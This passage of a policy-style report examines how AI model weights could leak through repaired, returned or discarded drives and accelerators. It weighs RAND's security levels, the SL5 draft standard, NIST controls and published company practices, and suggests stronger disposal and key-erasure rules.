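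Repair staff could also give an attacker access, because they have a legitimate reason to enter the building. RAND points out that their work needn't involve the sensitive machines as long as it gets them into the room. It cites a Yahoo News report about Stuxnet, an operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The planners reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant. An intelligence service willing to do that could also set up a company that repairs servers or buys old ones.

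RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5 for five groups of attackers, ranging from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. Discarded hardware doesn't have its own score because RAND counts it as direct physical access. The combined score isn't very useful for discarded hardware, since picking up a discarded drive takes far less skill than getting past guards. Each score also covers a single attempt against a company with only basic security. An operator that releases hundreds of drives a year gives attackers many attempts, and RAND notes that repeated attempts make a success more likely.

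The five security levels correspond to the five groups of attackers.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Measures most relevant to drives and repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt stored weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep encryption keys in a key management system, track copies of the weights, shred printed documents |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Store weights in a few central places on dedicated machines, follow NIST SP 800-171 |
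| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Ban other devices near the weights, meet the FedRAMP High standard |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervise everyone who enters, protect weights like top-secret information |

The only disposal measure on RAND's list is for paper, but the standards the list refers to from SL3 upward cover hardware disposal. SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, requires them to sanitize storage media before disposal or reuse. FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud companies, has stricter requirements. At SL5, protecting weights like top-secret information would presumably mean following the NSA's manual and destroying every drive.

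SL2 has no such rule, but the separate key management system may be more useful anyway, because it keeps the key off a dead drive. The system protects only files the operator encrypted, so a crash dump containing weights might still be readable. At SL5, RAND also rules out systems for recovering lost keys, which would remove the backup keys that can undo a cryptographic erase.

Much of RAND's other advice aims to limit how fast data can leave over a network. In one arrangement it suggests for SL3, the server storing the weights can send out only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying the contents of a 7.68 TB drive would take about 2,200 years, but the limit would not stop a technician from carrying the drive out.

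Another SL3 option lets engineers use the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. Taken literally, this rule excludes warranty returns and a visiting technician's laptop. The rule is a good one, but the operator would need to keep spare parts and a way to destroy drives inside the room.

### What the SL5 draft covers

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A budget of $1 billion would buy about 20,000 used servers at the asking price of the eBay cluster.

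The draft proposes keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. The company's most thoroughly vetted staff must constantly escort any vendor technician who enters. At least two authorized people must be present, and staff must log everything the technician does.

Escorting vendors' technicians could take a lot of staff time. At the return rates estimated from Meta's records, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have to escort a technician one to eight times a day if each GPU were swapped on a separate visit. The operator could reduce the number of visits by saving up repairs or persuading the manufacturer to train the operator's staff to do them.

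The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the secure area, so most technicians would have to leave their phones and laptops outside. The vendor couldn't diagnose a fault remotely, because the network has no outside connection. The operator's staff would have to run the diagnostic programs and check the results for anything sensitive before taking them out.

However, the draft creates a new reason for drives to leave. An enclave can send data out only slowly, to prevent anyone from copying a model over the network, so larger transfers between sites have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which several sites train a model together and exchange updates this way once a day. If two sites each sent one drive a day to the other, drives would make 730 trips a year. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might have a similar number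 of drive failures in a year.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on these trips but don't specify any. They are much stricter about network links between sites, where they require at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. An operator could protect carried drives similarly by encrypting the data on the server and then storing it on a self-encrypting drive. The operator should also send the keys by a different route and purge each drive before its next trip.

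Accelerators in an enclave must be able to detect tampering, and they may respond by erasing their secrets. This could protect a board that someone opens at a repair depot, although an unplugged board would need its own power source, such as a small battery, to erase anything. This protection will also require new hardware, because manufacturers don't claim that current accelerators are protected against physical attacks.

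The draft is more helpful on incoming parts. Staff must inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterward, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections could help with refurbished replacements. Contractors must also pass on their security requirements to subcontractors, which Morgan Stanley's movers failed to do.

### Why the draft leaves out disposal

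Version 0.1 has no section on maintenance or on protecting storage media, and its supply-chain section omits NIST's control for disposing of components. Thiergart and colleagues may still consider disposal important. They describe the draft as a partial overlay, a set of additions to existing government rules, and they limited it to measures that companies need to plan years ahead. They expect SL5 to also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and plan to explain the connection in later versions.

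That is a reasonable way to start, since AI companies don't need a new standard to begin wiping drives. But operators need to plan some disposal measures years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues argue that operators must ask chipmakers for security features while a chip is still in design. An operator that wants to erase a failed accelerator, and prove it has done so, would have to ask just as early. A room for destroying drives is also much easier to include in a new secure building than to add later.

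### What the general rules require

The rules that both proposals fall back on come largely from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. NIST sorts many of the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, depending on how much harm a security failure could do. Federal agencies have to use them, and other organizations can choose to. The most relevant controls for repair and disposal are these:

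| Control | What the organization has to do | Lowest baseline that includes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MA-2 | Approve the removal of equipment for outside repair, and sanitize it first | Low |
| MA-3(3) | Stop maintenance equipment from leaving with the organization's data on it | Moderate |
| MA-5 | Keep a list of authorized technicians, and supervise any who lack the required access | Low |
| MA-5(1) | Clear volatile memory and remove or disconnect drives before technicians without clearance start work | High |
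| MP-6 | Sanitize media before disposal, release or reuse, as thoroughly as the data requires | Low |
| MP-6(1) | Approve, track, document and verify sanitization and disposal | High |
| SR-12 | Dispose of chosen components by chosen methods | Low |

MA-3(3) applies to equipment such as a technician's laptop and USB sticks. The operator can check that they hold none of its data, wipe or destroy them, or keep them on site. A designated official can also approve an exception, but that would be unwise for a laptop that had been connected to a server holding weights.

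MA-5(1) is especially useful for GPU servers. Staff would unplug the server and remove its drives before the technician arrived, which would protect against most of what a dishonest technician could do. If staff can't clear or remove something, the operator has to find another safeguard.

These controls would have addressed most of what went wrong at Morgan Stanley, but only if someone had enforced them.

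Another weakness is that NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organization to fill in. The operator decides what information to remove from equipment before a repair (MA-2), which media to sanitize and how (MP-6), and which components to cover and how to dispose of them (SR-12). An operator that considered only drives when filling in the blanks could comply with these controls and still send out switches and management controllers with passwords on them.

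An overlay for AI could suggest better answers:

- **Information to remove before a repair (MA-2):** weights, checkpoints, crash dumps, passwords and keys.
- **Media to sanitize (MP-6):** every drive from a server that could read the weights, whether or not anyone remembers saving weights to it.
- **Components that need a disposal method (SR-12):** accelerator boards, network equipment and security chips, as well as drives.

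The proposals also start from different baselines. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a website that lists controls for the planned standard, SL5 starts from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud companies that handle secret information. Those rules include FedRAMP High. In an outline of its planned overlays for AI systems, NIST (2026) assumes only that an organization has implemented the moderate baseline, though it invited other suggestions.

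An operator at the moderate level wouldn't have to remove drives before a technician's visit or verify each erasure. That may be fine for a company that uses AI to sort invoices, but a developer with a leading model should start from the high baseline.

### Newer guidance from NIST and the NSA

NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centers adds nothing on disposal. Guo and Tomlinson expect hardware to fail daily, and sometimes hourly, but they focus on keeping training jobs running rather than on where the broken parts go. They want operators to keep chain-of-custody records for training data, from its arrival to its influence on the weights, but don't ask for the same records for drives.

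The proposals do make one point relevant to repairs, that malicious firmware can survive a disk replacement. If a server came back from a repair depot with altered firmware on its motherboard, installing new drives wouldn't fix it.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave physical security, the supply chain and personnel to separate work, where rules on repair and disposal might fit better. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026.

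The NSA and partner agencies addressed disposal in their May 2025 guidance on AI data security. They referred owners to NIST's sanitization guide (SP 800-88) and advised them to erase drives before reusing or decommissioning them. They listed cryptographic erase, block erase and overwriting as methods, none of which works on a dead drive.

The NSA's own sanitization manual doesn't accept any of them. The guidance is for anyone who trains or runs an AI system, so the agency may reasonably think that most AI data is less sensitive than state secrets. But a developer that expects foreign intelligence services to target its weights has more in common with the NSA than with most of the guidance's readers, and should consider following the stricter manual.

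### What AI companies have published

In a May 2024 post about securing AI infrastructure, OpenAI listed conventional controls it expected AI data centers to need, including bans on data-bearing devices entering or leaving and requirements for destroying data. It also suggested research into ways to wipe a data center's data remotely if someone broke in. OpenAI didn't explain what happens to its own failed drives.

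Anthropic announced stricter security in May 2025, with more than 100 controls. It highlighted limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Like the limits that RAND suggests, these would slow a hacker but not someone who carries a drive out of the building. The announcement didn't discuss failed or retired hardware.

Security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply endorsement. It also doesn't show that either company already follows the draft.

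Both companies have SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. The audit criteria include making data unrecoverable before the company stops protecting the device that holds it. But the reports are usually confidential, and a company that rents servers can leave its cloud provider's disposal practices to the provider's own audit.

Cloud providers' practices matter because AI developers rent much of their computing from them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have published more than OpenAI or Anthropic about how they dispose of drives, but mostly in general terms for cloud customers. These documents don't show whether a drive that held a leading model's weights gets special treatment.

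RAND accepts that AI companies can't responsibly share everything about their security. But a company could promise that no intact drive that has held its current weights will leave the building. This promise wouldn't give an attacker any useful information, and an auditor could confirm each year that the company had kept it.

### Failed accelerators

For drives, the high baseline is probably enough if the operator chooses good values for the parameters it leaves open and someone checks the work. The rules are harder to apply to accelerators. MA-2 requires the operator to sanitize equipment before it goes out for repair, but a failed accelerator may not respond to commands, and nobody can remove its high-bandwidth memory. The one-hour rule deals with that memory but not with the board's small flash chips, which the operator may have no approved way to erase.

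MA-5(1) can also hinder diagnosis. It requires staff to clear the memory before an uncleared technician starts work, but some faults disappear when the power goes off. For those faults, the operator would have to use its own staff or devise another safeguard.

The operator shouldn't assume that one GPU's share of the weights is harmless. RAND suggests that as little as a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities, though it doubts that 1% would be of much use. If a server splits a model evenly over eight GPUs, any two of them hold a quarter of the weights.

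The proposals could also make failed accelerators more sensitive. An unplugged GPU today probably holds no key that would decrypt weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, which would hold the decryption keys in its own protected storage. At SL4, RAND similarly recommends that the key to the weights exist only inside the protected environment where the model runs.

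Both designs make it harder to steal weights from a running server. But if a key remains in the accelerator after the power goes off, it leaves the data center when the board is sent for repair. A thief who already had the encrypted weights would then have a good reason to look for the board. Thiergart and colleagues don't explain how an operator should erase keys from an accelerator that no longer works.

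An operator could avoid this problem by using accelerators that set up new keys for each session and lose them when the power goes off, as the H100 does in its confidential computing mode. If the accelerator needs a permanent key, the operator should make sure it can't decrypt any stored copy of the weights. Otherwise, the operator would have to re-encrypt the weights every time a board left the data center, and that wouldn't protect copies that someone had already stolen. A later version of the SL5 standard could require chipmakers to design accelerators so that no key that decrypts weights survives a loss of power.
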